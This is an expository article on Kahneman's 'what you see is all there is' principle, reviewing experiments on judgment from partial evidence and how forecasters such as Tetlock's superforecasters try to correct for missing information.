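# WYSIATI: Kahneman's "what you see is all there is" and its use in forecasting

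## What Kahneman meant by "what you see is all there is"

In the psychology of judgment, "what you see is all there is" (WYSIATI) is the principle that people form opinions from the evidence at hand as if no relevant evidence were missing. Daniel Kahneman, a Princeton psychologist, gave the principle its name and abbreviation in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, largely for research with Amos Tversky. Forecasters later adopted the idea, most visibly in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

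Kahneman illustrates the idea by asking whether a woman called Mindik will be a good leader, telling readers only that she is intelligent and strong. Most readers immediately think yes. He then points out that the next two adjectives could have been "corrupt" and "cruel". Few readers will have begun by asking what they would need to know about someone before judging her as a leader. If asked, any of them could have said that honesty matters in a leader and that they knew nothing about Mindik's, but this gap neither bothered them nor affected their answer. In Gallup's *The Truth About How We Think*, an interview about the book, Kahneman summarized the idea as "you don't allow for what you don't know."

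### From a few facts to a firm belief

Kahneman explains the habit by dividing thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic thinking that takes little effort and comes with no sense of control, as when someone sees that a face is angry or completes the phrase "bread and…". System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24 or filling out a tax form. He took the labels from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, and he did not believe that the brain contains two such parts. In *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking*, a talk he gave shortly before the book came out, Kahneman (2011) called them "two fictitious characters" and said he was losing friends over them. He defended using them because people remember a character's habits far more easily than a list of processes. In *The Battle Between Intuition and Deliberation*, American Scientist's reviewer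 still thought the words "intuition" and "deliberation" would have been enough. A sentence such as "System 1 jumps to a conclusion" is best read as shorthand for a person jumping to a conclusion quickly and without intending to.

The process starts when a sentence, a face or a memory activates some ideas, which activate others linked to them. At any moment only a small part of what a person knows is active, and the rest, in Kahneman's phrase, "might as well not exist". System 1 then settles on the interpretation that best connects the active ideas, without the person noticing the alternatives. People who read that Ann is approaching the bank picture a building with tellers and don't realize they have ruled out a riverbank.

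People should account for missing evidence at this point, but that requires keeping several versions of the story open, in this case an honest Mindik and a corrupt one. Kahneman assigns that work to System 2, because holding incompatible interpretations in mind takes effort. System 1 produces one version, along with a feeling of confidence that depends on the story's coherence, meaning how well its pieces fit together, and on how easily the story came to mind. The amount and quality of the evidence matter very little. Warnings do not help much either. Kahneman told his audience that people draw full inferences even from information they have been told is probably unreliable, unless they reject it as a lie. System 2 sometimes steps in, as when people buying a home look for facts they do not have, but more often it endorses the story it receives.

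On this account, knowing less can make a story easier to believe. A story loses coherence when its parts conflict, and two facts have fewer ways to conflict than six. Kahneman describes a variation on a classic experiment by Solomon Asch. Participants read three adjectives about a man (intelligent, industrious, impulsive) and then three more (critical, stubborn, envious) that supposedly described somebody else. They could imagine a person who fit each set. When asked whether all six could plausibly describe one man, most participants thought it impossible.

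Kahneman noticed something similar when he marked exams as a young professor. He read each student's essays in a row, and his marks for any one student were strikingly uniform. He began to suspect that the first essay was influencing how he judged the others, so he switched to marking everyone's first essay, then everyone's second, without looking at the earlier marks. Now the same student might get a top mark and a poor one, and Kahneman felt much less sure of his grading. He took the discomfort as a good sign, because the old consistency had been spurious and he now had several more or less independent judgments of each student instead of effectively one.

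Judgments from scant evidence can still be good. Kahneman could tell his wife's mood from one word on the telephone, and he counted that as real expertise. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, an article adapted from the book, Kahneman (2011) gives two conditions for trusting an intuition: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a fair chance to learn its regularities, with good feedback on mistakes. He thinks long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. People can feel just as certain of an unsound intuition as of a sound one.

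### The older finding about confidence

Kahneman and Tversky linked coherence to confidence long before the abbreviation existed. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they argued that people predict by representativeness, choosing the outcome that most resembles the evidence. People's confidence then depends on how much better that outcome fits the evidence than the alternatives do, and consistent evidence makes for a better fit. For example, people are surer that a student will average a B after seeing two Bs than after seeing an A and a C.

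That may sound harmless, or even sensible. To show where it goes wrong, the two psychologists asked people to predict students' grade averages from pairs of aptitude tests. They told their subjects that all the tests were equally good predictors of college performance, but that the scores in one pair were highly correlated and the scores in the other pair were not. Two tests that nearly always agree are partly measuring the same thing twice, so the second adds little. For two equally valid tests, the standard formula is

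R² = 2r² / (1 + c)

where r is each test's correlation with the grade average, c is the correlation between the tests, and R is the correlation that the best combination of the two can reach. Take r = 0.4 as an illustration. If the tests are unrelated (c = 0), R is about 0.57. If they are closely related (c = 0.8), it drops to about 0.42. The subjects' confidence ran the other way. They were surer of their predictions from the correlated pair, across the whole range of scores.

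Kahneman and Tversky called this kind of unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity. Kahneman first experienced it in the 1950s, during his national service in the Israeli army, when he helped to assess candidates for officer training. He and a colleague watched groups of eight soldiers try to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall, and felt certain afterwards who would make an officer. Every few months they compared their forecasts with the training school's verdicts and found that the forecasts were barely better than blind guesses. They still felt as certain as before about the next batch of candidates. In 2011 Kahneman called the episode a perfect instance of WYSIATI, because he and his colleague had built a story from an hour on an obstacle field and had no way to allow for everything else that would shape a soldier's career.

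The 1973 experiment can't support that last step, because Kahneman and Tversky varied how well the pieces of evidence agreed with each other but not how much evidence was missing. The claim about missing evidence needs studies that deliberately withhold some. Kahneman's main support for it in the book is *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), a study of one-sided legal arguments.

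### What the principle explains

Kahneman uses WYSIATI to help explain a long list of errors, starting with overconfidence. Overconfidence is usually measured by calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) define a person as well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of correct answers at each level of confidence equals that level. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of 100 events and about 90 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 happen, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence can also show up in ranges, for instance when someone's "90% certain" ranges for a set of unknown quantities contain the true figure only 60% of the time.

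Calibration is a property of many judgments, so one miss at 90% doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated. A person can also be calibrated without knowing the outcome. Someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but has no idea how any of them will land. Calibration requires people to be, as Yudkowsky puts it in *Well-calibrated probabilities*, "no more or less certain than our information warrants". WYSIATI would tend to make them overconfident. Part of the reason for saying 70% rather than 90% is that unseen facts may point the other way, and a person who gives those facts no weight loses that reason for caution.

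Framing effects are changes in judgment caused by a change in wording alone. Patients find "the odds of survival one month after surgery are 90%" more reassuring than "mortality within one month of surgery is 10%", although the two statements are equivalent. On Kahneman's account, a person normally meets only one of the two wordings and reacts to that one. The person lacks the other description of the same fact, which would have stirred a different feeling, but isn't missing any evidence in the ordinary sense.

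The third case is neglect of the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. Kahneman describes Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail, and asks whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer. Most people say librarian, but the United States has more than 20 male farmers for every male librarian. Even if the description fitted half of all male librarians and only one male farmer in twenty (invented figures), it would still fit at least twice as many farmers as librarians. Kahneman's explanation is that people didn't think about how many farmers there are.

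An earlier result of Kahneman's suggests that this probably isn't the whole explanation. He and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely it was that each man was an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the second group should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the odds in the first. If the first group gave a sketch a 50% chance of describing an engineer, the second should have given it about 84%. The groups' average estimates were 50% and 55%. One sketch, of a capable and well-liked man named Dick, gave no information about his profession, and the median estimate for it was 50% in both groups. When people had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly.

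The base rate was printed in the instructions, so these people had it in front of them. An example from Kahneman's talk may explain what happened. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was green. People mostly put the chance that it was green at 80%, ignoring the mix of cabs (the correct figure is about 41%). But if they hear instead that the two companies are the same size and that blue cabs cause 85% of cab accidents, they do use the number, because it suggests that blue-cab drivers are reckless. People seem to use a statistic once it fits into a causal story. In these experiments, then, the coherence of the story explains people's judgments better than missing information does. One could save the slogan by taking "what you see" to mean "whatever gets into the story",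 but that would make it nearly circular.

WYSIATI is therefore better understood as an organising principle than as a single effect with a measurable size. Kahneman called it "a general rule" and claimed only that it helps to explain the biases on his list. Depending on the case, people may fail to consider a fact nobody has told them, an equivalent wording, or a number they know but do not think of, and evidence for one of these failures is not necessarily evidence for the others.

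### Availability and confirmation bias

Two better-known biases are easy to confuse with WYSIATI. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kahneman and Tversky asked whether K appears more often as the first or the third letter in English words. Words that begin with K are easier to think of, so people tend to pick the first position, though K is more often the third letter. The question about Mindik involves no frequency and hardly any recall. People get it wrong because they give no weight to the information they don't have.

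Availability and WYSIATI can occur together. Kahneman had long believed that adultery was more common among politicians than among doctors or lawyers, and had thought up reasons why. Eventually he realised that journalists are much more likely to report politicians' affairs. Availability is the ease with which examples came to his mind, while WYSIATI is his failure, for years, to ask about unreported affairs.

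Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out or favour evidence for a belief one already holds, or for an idea that a question has suggested. People asked "Is Sam friendly?" remember different things about Sam than people asked "Is Sam unfriendly?" WYSIATI doesn't require a prior belief or a suggested idea. Readers have no view of Mindik and no stake in her career, yet they still jump to a conclusion. The difference matters for correcting the error, because a person can weigh the available evidence fairly and never wonder what is missing from it. Kahneman did not always separate the two. One of the sample remarks at the end of his chapter is "They didn't want more information that might spoil their story. WYSIATI." People who avoid information for that reason already suspect that there is more to see, which is closer to confirmation bias.

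## Experiments on judging from partial evidence

In their study of one-sided legal arguments, Brenner and colleagues gave people a fair chance to correct for the missing arguments. They used six court cases adapted from real ones. In one, a union representative sues a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager called the police because the representative would not stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Each case had a neutral background paragraph and a short set of arguments for each side. Some students acted as jurors, reading both sides and voting. The others read only the background for two cases, the background and the plaintiff's arguments for two more, and the background and the defendant's arguments for the remaining two. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff.

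With each case, the experimenters reminded these students that the jurors had read more than they had, so the other side's arguments were a known unknown, something relevant that the students knew they lacked. Those arguments were also fairly easy to guess, because neither side's arguments added any facts to the background. Yet students who had read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. The first group predicted more votes for the plaintiff in all six cases, by between half a vote and almost six, and the gap tended to be widest where both sides had strong arguments.

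Some gap would be reasonable in any single case, because a reader who finds the plaintiff's arguments surprisingly good has learned something about how the jurors will vote. Over many cases, though, the good and bad surprises should roughly cancel. Six cases aren't many, but six gaps in the same direction are hard to attribute to luck. The figures that Brenner and colleagues report imply that the jurors gave the plaintiff a little under 10 votes on average, so readers of the defendant's side were about right, while readers of the plaintiff's side were about two and a half votes too high.

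Fuller arguments did not narrow the gap. When actors delivered two of the cases on video, speaking for nearly four minutes a side, the gap was 4.9 votes, compared with 3.6 for the written versions of the same cases.

Outside a courtroom, people often don't know that there is another side to hear. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied this situation in *The illusion of information adequacy*. They had 1,261 people in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and one side's three arguments, and nobody told them that anything was missing.

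In the control group, 55% recommended a merger. The share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who had read only the case for merging, and about 32 points lower among those who had read only the case against. All the groups thought their information was equally adequate and that they were equally competent to decide. WYSIATI predicts this, but the test was easy to pass because, as Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge, people who had no way of knowing about the other arguments would naturally assume that they had enough information.

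Gehlbach and colleagues let some participants read the missing arguments afterwards and expected them to stick to their first opinions, but this prediction failed. About two-thirds did keep their original recommendation, but enough switched that overall support for a merger ended up close to the control group's. People defending a belief would have been harder to move. These participants seem to have based their answers on the information they had, then reconsidered when they got more. However, the school was fictional, and the researchers suspect that people would change their minds less easily on a subject like capital punishment, about which they already have opinions.

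### How partial evidence affects confidence

Kahneman's account implies that people who have seen less should feel no less sure, and perhaps surer.

Brenner and colleagues measured confidence by asking each student for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true number of votes. Students who had heard only one side should have given wider ranges than the jurors, who had heard both sides and also made predictions. Their ranges were slightly narrower, at 10.4 votes against 11.1 for the jurors, and 7.9 against 8.6 in the video version. Both differences are statistically reliable, but each is less than one vote on a scale from 0 to 20. They also don't show how overconfident anyone was, because the researchers compared the widths of the ranges without reporting how often the ranges contained the true number.

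Most of the students understood in principle that hearing only one side should leave them less confident. In a later experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked people who had read one side whether hearing both would make them more or less confident. Sixty percent said more and 25% said less.

The school study produced a somewhat clearer difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants who read half the arguments rated their confidence at 0.71, against 0.65 in the control group. Among those who then read the other half, confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Gehlbach and colleagues had not listed confidence among their main predictions, so this result is exploratory. Their design also can't show whether people were surer because the shorter article contained fewer arguments or because its arguments all pointed the same way.

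An older study suggests that confidence depends more on whether the evidence agrees than on how much of it there is. *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 1982), a reprint of work from 1965, found that psychologists who read more material about a person became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. The rise in confidence looks like the opposite of the jury result. Brenner and colleagues reply that Oskamp's extra material was generally consistent with what his judges had already read, whereas a second set of legal arguments contradicts the first. They point to experiments by Peterson and Pitz in which people predicted how many games a baseball team would win. People generally gave wider ranges when the facts about a team conflicted, such as good pitching and poor hitting.

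The reply is plausible and matches the older finding that people are more confident when the evidence fits together, but it compares experiments that differ in many other ways. If it is right, the amount of evidence someone has seen is a poor guide to whether they are too confident. A person with a thick file of consistent material may be more likely to be overconfident than a person with two conflicting documents.

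### A task with an exact right answer

*What You See Is All There Is* (2020), by the economist Benjamin Enke, used a task in which the right allowance for unseen evidence can be calculated, whereas nobody can say exactly how many votes a student should have added for a lawyer they had not heard. A computer draws six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, with repeats allowed, and participants earn money for estimating the average of the six. They first see one number and guess whether the average is above or below 100. The computer then shows them all the remaining numbers on the side they chose. If there are fewer than three, it adds numbers from the other side to bring the total to three.

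Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started, so they could work out that after a guess of "above", any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. After a guess of "below", the average was 130.

A person who considers only the visible numbers will calculate

estimate = (sum of visible numbers) / N

where N is how many numbers are visible. The correct calculation fills in the hidden ones:

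estimate = (sum of visible numbers + (6 − N) × E) / 6

where E is the expected value of a hidden number, either 70 or 130.

In the first task the opening number was 130. Participants who guessed "above" then saw 130, 150 and 70. They saw the 70 because only two of the other five numbers were above 100. The four visible numbers average 120, but counting the two hidden numbers as 70 each gives the correct estimate of 620/6, or about 103.3. Both hidden numbers were actually 50, so the true average was 96.7. Participants couldn't have worked out that figure from what they saw, but 103.3 is much closer to it than 120.

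The median answer was 110. A control group also saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number, which gave them the same information in visible form. Their median answer was 103. To compare people across all eight tasks, Enke scored each answer from 0 (fully correct) to 1 (hidden numbers ignored entirely). Participants outside the control group scored 0.49 on average.

Participants were split in a way that average doesn't show. For 60% of them, the most typical answer was either exactly right or exactly what one gets by ignoring the hidden numbers. Only 53% answered consistently enough to have a stable method, and 87% of those used one of these two. Hardly anyone settled on a partial correction. The less consistent participants fell in between, with an average score of 0.35. The division between people who took the hidden numbers into account and people who did not therefore describes only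 about half of the participants well.

Economists call this error selection neglect, which means treating a filtered sample as if it were the whole. Enke tested whether the filter caused the error by removing it. In this version, the computer showed four of eight numbers, chosen at random. Each hidden number now had an expected value of 100, so someone whose visible numbers averaged 120 should have answered 110. Participants ignored the hidden numbers about as much as before. The arithmetic wasn't too hard either, because almost 80% of participants in the filtered versions gave the right value when he asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100. The hidden numbers apparently never came to mind, which is closer to Kahneman's claim than a failure to understand filters would be.

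### When people do allow for what is missing

If people neglect missing evidence because it doesn't come to mind, a reminder should help. Enke gave one group a one-line reminder to also pay attention to the draws they could not see. The average neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

Brenner and colleagues had found much the same with their court cases. They asked some students to say, before predicting the vote, whether they expected the unseen arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. Predictions from readers of the two sides differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. On average the students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker, so a low opinion of the other side can't account for much of the bias. The forecasting technique "consider the unknowns" uses the same kind of prompt.

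Enke also tried less direct help. He gave another group six practice tasks and told them the true average and their earnings after each round, but they showed no sign of improvement. In an earlier set of experiments, he showed people the estimates of two others who had received the same information. Most kept their own answer, even when the others disagreed.

The difficulty of the visible part of the task also matters. Enke compared two versions in which participants who had correctly guessed "above" could infer that any hidden number was 70. This inference was equally easy in both versions, but the visible numbers were easy to average in one (such as 130, 130, 130 and 130) and harder in the other (such as 150, 104, 148 and 114). The average neglect score was 0.13 in the easy version and between 0.2 and 0.3 higher in the harder one. Participants who were occupied with averaging the harder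 numbers were less likely to think of the hidden ones.

A reminder may not be enough when people don't know how the evidence was filtered. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each of 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, each equally likely. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with 10% probability. The students then guessed how many red balls the urn held. Students who allowed for the filter should have guessed 60 about a third of the time.

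Students who knew the exact rule guessed 60 in 31% of cases, so on average they showed no neglect. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed 60 in 53% of cases, and those who had no warning did so in 57%, which is not reliably different. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence tended to grow over the rounds. Yet many of those without the rule saw samples that should have made them suspicious, since even with 60 red balls in the urn, the chance of drawing 20 reds in a row is about 1 in 27,000.

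It isn't clear what these students should have done instead, because a person can know that a sample is biased without knowing how far to correct for it, or even in which direction. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that some of them noticed the problem but ignored it because they couldn't quantify it. Their guesses may then be defensible, but their confidence is harder to excuse, because a student who doesn't know the rule should be less sure than one who does.

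Knowing how the evidence was selected doesn't always protect people either, as Enke's main result shows. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, found the same in an investment game. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22, and each investor sees only one die before deciding. Investors can also look up past projects, but only those that were funded. If an investor's own die shows 5, the project has a 10% chance of success. But if earlier investors looked at a different die and funded only projects where it showed 8 or more (an invented cutoff), the success rate among funded projects with a 5 on the first die would be 30%. An investor who relies on the record will therefore be too optimistic, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

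Participants knew how the dice worked, but most still relied on the record. In a second experiment, Barron and colleagues classified an overwhelming majority of participants as at least partly naive about the filter, though participants were less naive when the process was simpler. Once people had the rule, they may have been able to use it in the urn task but not in the investment game because the urn task was easier.

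### Whether fast thinking is the cause

The answers in the number task at first led Enke to doubt Kahneman's view that System 1 is to blame for neglecting unseen information. Enke (2017), in the working-paper version of *What You See Is All There Is*, pointed out that people who neglected the hidden numbers often gave exactly the average of the visible ones, which gut feeling would not produce. They also spent nearly as long on each task as people who answered correctly. Based on the relationship between time and accuracy in his data, they would have needed about four extra minutes per task to reach the right answer, when the average time was under one minute. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Complexity, Mental Frames, and Neglect* (2017), he described the error as "deliberate and confidently executed calculations".

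The urn experiment produced similar results. López-Pérez and colleagues gave their students a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions with a tempting wrong answer that a person has to stop and reject. Among students who knew that draws were missing but not how the computer chose them, the more reflective ones were more likely to guess as if they had seen everything. If WYSIATI were simply a failure to reflect, they should have been less likely to do so. Students who weren't told that draws were missing showed the same tendency, but it was too weak to be statistically reliable. Enke, however, found less neglect of missing evidence among people with better school grades. The two findings are compatible because Enke's participants had enough information to work out a correction, while the students in the urn experiment did not. Careful people may be better at carrying out whatever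 calculation they have chosen, even if it is the wrong one.

None of this rules System 1 out. Averaging four numbers takes deliberate effort, but a person first has to settle on those four numbers, and that step could still be quick and unnoticed. By 2020 Enke allowed for this, writing that the mistaken picture of the task might come from System 1, or from memory, if people recall a familiar kind of problem in which averaging what they see is the right method. Kahneman's own description also allows for a quick first step followed by deliberate work, because he has System 2 working with the story that System 1 supplies. But this means that slow, careful errors support his account just as much as quick ones do. An experiment that varied how long people had to think would be a better test, and neither Enke nor López-Pérez and colleagues ran one.

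The results count against a simpler version of the idea, in which people neglect missing evidence because they don't try hard enough. Participants who had to average the awkward numbers took longer than those with the easy ones, but they neglected the missing evidence more.

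## How forecasters took up the idea and try to correct for it

If extra effort doesn't make people think of missing evidence, forecasters need another way to bring it to mind. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner describe people who seem to have found several. Most of them took part in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched in 2011 to compete in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Over four years, more than 20,000 volunteers estimated probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world affairs, mostly looking between a month and a year ahead. Tetlock named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

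Tetlock and Gardner say that a defining feature of intuition is its "insensitivity to the quality of the evidence" (around p. 35, quoted in Biopolitics and Bionews's 2016 notes on the book). They think intuition has to work this way because a person who sees a shadow that might be a lion can't stop to ask whether the evidence is flawed or whether better evidence exists elsewhere. Someone with three months to answer a question about the eurozone has time to ask both questions, but may feel sure of an answer long before doing so.

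In a later chapter they apply WYSIATI to General Michael Flynn. In 2014, as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he told an interviewer that the world was in "a period of prolonged societal conflict that is pretty unprecedented". Flynn spent three hours a day reading reports of conflicts and other bad news. They write that he could have learned that his claim was wrong by searching for "global conflict trends". They call WYSIATI "the mother of all cognitive illusions" and compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who knows they are equal.

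If Flynn was wrong, his mistake was selection neglect. Like the investors who looked up only funded projects, he had plenty of evidence, but all of it had been selected in the same way. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. Tetlock and Gardner infer the cause from one remark and a reading habit, and elsewhere they reject phrases like "pretty unprecedented" as too vague to score.

### Whether the best forecasters escape it

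Kahneman doubted that superforecasters could correct for WYSIATI for long, and Tetlock partly agreed. Both thought that a single lapse in deliberate thinking could always lead a superforecaster to a bad forecast, according to Principus' *Philip Tetlock, Dan Gardner* (2022), a collection of extracts from *Superforecasting*. Kahneman worked with Mellers to test how well superforecasters resist scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore the size or duration that a question mentions. In an older study of this bias, people offered about $80 to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds, whether there were 2,000 birds or 200,000.

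One group of forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and another estimated the chance for six months. Regular forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk is the same each quarter, a 40% chance over three months implies 1 − 0.6² = 64% over six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, which is much closer to consistent, since 15% over three months implies about 28% over six.

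Tetlock explains that superforecasters also considered time frames other than the one in the question, and that some had practised such corrections until they became automatic. He may be right, but the test provides little evidence about how people handle missing information. Everyone could read the time frame in the question, so the regular forecasters' error was more like ignoring a base rate they had been given than overlooking something they couldn't see. Superforecasters were also selected for their accuracy, so comparing them with other people can't show which of their habits protected them from the error.

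### The remedies and what each one corrects

Superforecasters usually start with the outside view, a prediction based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way, and then turn to the inside view, which is based on the details of the case. To judge whether Vietnam and China will clash at their border in the next year, a forecaster first finds out how often they have clashed. If they clash about once every five years, the forecaster starts with a base rate of 20% and then adjusts for current politics. This makes a coherent story less persuasive, because the base rate comes from cases outside the story. The order matters because people tend to adjust too little from whatever number they start with.

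Kahneman had once needed this advice himself. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, he was on a team that expected to write a school textbook in two or three years. When the team considered how other textbook projects had gone, they realised that these took about seven years on average and that many never finished. Their own took eight years. The team had known enough to make a better forecast but hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

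Some questions have no obvious class of similar cases. In 2012 IARPA asked whether Swiss or French investigators would find elevated levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Nobody keeps statistics on such exhumations. Tetlock and Gardner reason that the chance must be at least 20%, or the authorities would not have dug up the body, and at most 80%, or the proof would have emerged before the burial. They start from the midpoint, 50%. That is hardly a base rate, because it mostly reflects the forecaster's lack of information.

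Breaking the question into parts is more useful here. Many people would instead answer an easier question, whether Israel poisoned Arafat. Bill Flack, a retired government employee and superforecaster, listed several ways the remains could test positive for polonium: Israel could have poisoned Arafat, his Palestinian enemies could have done it, or someone could have contaminated the remains afterwards to make it look like poisoning. Polonium also decays quickly, so it might not be detectable after years in the ground. A list like this makes forecasters less likely to settle on one version of events and identifies some missing information they can look up. It doesn't help them account for possibilities they never think of.

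Other people might think of evidence a forecaster has missed, or might have read something the forecaster hasn't. The Good Judgment Project put some volunteers in online teams and encouraged them to challenge each other's reasoning. Tetlock and Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* interprets such figures as reductions in the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. One superforecaster wrote software to counteract the pull of like-minded views. But opposing views correct for missing evidence only if they rest on different evidence, so colleagues who read the same reports as Flynn would have been little help to him.

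In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised for groups about to commit to a plan, people imagine that the plan or forecast has turned out badly and write down why. This addresses the confidence that comes from coherence, because anyone who can write a believable account of the failure has found a second story that fits the same facts. Tetlock and Gardner describe a similar exercise, in which people assume that their first judgment is wrong, consider why, and then judge again. Combining the two estimates improves accuracy almost as much as getting a second person's estimate. But the exercise can bring up only what the forecaster already knows or can imagine.

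### Listing the unknowns

None of these techniques requires people to ask directly what information they lack. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested that question on its own in *Known Unknowns* (2017), citing WYSIATI as part of the case for asking it.

Researchers first tested whether people who think about missing information are less overconfident. At the University of Colorado, 134 students answered ten trivia questions with two options each and said how sure they were. For three of the questions, they also typed out their reasons for being more or less confident, and later rated each reason from 1 (about something completely known) to 7 (about something completely unknown). On those three questions, they were 67.4% confident on average and right 62.2% of the time. Each one-point increase in the rating went with about 3 percentage points less confidence and about 4 percentage points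 less overconfidence.

This result helps separate WYSIATI from confirmation bias. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis judged how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. That balance explained only 2% of the variation in confidence, and adding the students' ratings of how much was unknown raised the figure to 15%. These figures don't show which factor influenced the other, however, because students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention gaps in their knowledge.

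Walters and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with a prompt they called "consider the unknowns". Before stating their confidence, people wrote down two missing facts that would help them choose. Asked which of four cars had the largest engine, someone might write that they didn't know whether one was a sedan or an SUV. The experiments compared this prompt with "consider the alternative", a technique Koriat and colleagues had tested in 1980, in which people write down why an answer they rejected might be right.

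In Study 2, 254 people recruited through the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight four-option questions with one of the two prompts or none. In Study 3, 250 older participants answered ten two-option questions without a prompt and then ten more with one.

| | Confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1 | 37.6 | 23.5 |
| Study 2, consider the unknowns | 56.8 | 41.3 | 15.5 |
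| Study 2, consider the alternative | 61.4 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Study 3, before considering the unknowns | 67.8 | 62.3 | 5.5 |
| Study 3, with the unknowns | 62.8 | 62.0 | 0.8 |
| Study 3, before considering the alternative | 68.0 | 63.5 | 4.5 |
| Study 3, with the alternative | 66.0 | 62.6 | 3.4 |

Considering the unknowns reliably reduced overconfidence in Studies 2 and 3, but it did not reliably make people more accurate in either. In Study 2, almost half of the 8-point drop in overconfidence may be due to a chance difference in accuracy. The Study 3 result is clearer, because nearly all of the drop came from lower confidence.

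The abstract describes the new prompt as "more effective" than considering the alternative. This is true for lowering confidence, at least in Study 3, but the difference in overconfidence between the two prompts was not statistically significant in either experiment. Considering the alternative had its own advantage in Study 2, where people who did so got more answers right than people given no prompt, perhaps because arguing for a rejected answer sometimes persuaded them to switch.

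A prompt that made everyone less confident would do harm where people were already cautious enough. Walters and colleagues checked for this by dividing the topics in Study 3. On topics where people tended to be overconfident, such as the calories in food, listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points. On the others, such as the populations of US states, people were already slightly underconfident, and the prompt made no reliable difference. However, the difference in the prompt's effect between the two sets of topics fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

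### Why the prompt needs some expertise

Walters and colleagues distinguish known unknowns from two kinds of gap that people don't notice. A retrievable unknown is a gap that a person would recognise if prompted to look for it. An unretrievable unknown is one they couldn't recognise without first learning why it matters.

Their example is an analyst judging whether Iraq has nuclear weapons. If she realises that she doesn't know whether Iraq has enriched uranium, that is a known unknown. If she understands why uranium matters but doesn't think of it, the gap is retrievable, because a prompt could bring it to mind. If she has never heard that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, she won't think to ask about it, however many unknowns she lists.

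The method should therefore work better for people who know the subject, though Walters and colleagues did not test this. The reminders in Enke's number task and the jury study worked under favourable conditions, because participants could infer roughly what was missing.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to forecasting. Every trivia question already has an answer, and anyone can look up the missing facts. A forecaster may be missing facts like these, but the outcome also depends on events that nobody can yet know about. Listing both might help even more than it does in a quiz, or the list might be so long that the forecaster answers 50% to every question.

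### Confidence in a real tournament

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) provides the best comparison for actual forecasts. It analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 members of the Good Judgment Project, excluding superforecasters, on 344 questions over three years. On average, these forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, compared with about 9 in a review of earlier studies and 12 among the political experts in Tetlock's previous research. Those experts were overconfident by more than 20 points on long-term forecasts in their own fields.

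The tournament forecasters did worse when they felt certain. Outcomes they rated 100% likely happened only 84% of the time, and very confident forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. WYSIATI would predict these early errors, since forecasters have seen the least at that point. Moore and colleagues suggest another reason: some people were gambling on a bold forecast in the hope of an outstanding score.

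Training and teamwork both reduced overconfidence. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. Training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those in teams. Training worked mostly by lowering confidence, while teamwork worked mostly by improving accuracy. The effect of the training lasted for the whole forecasting year.

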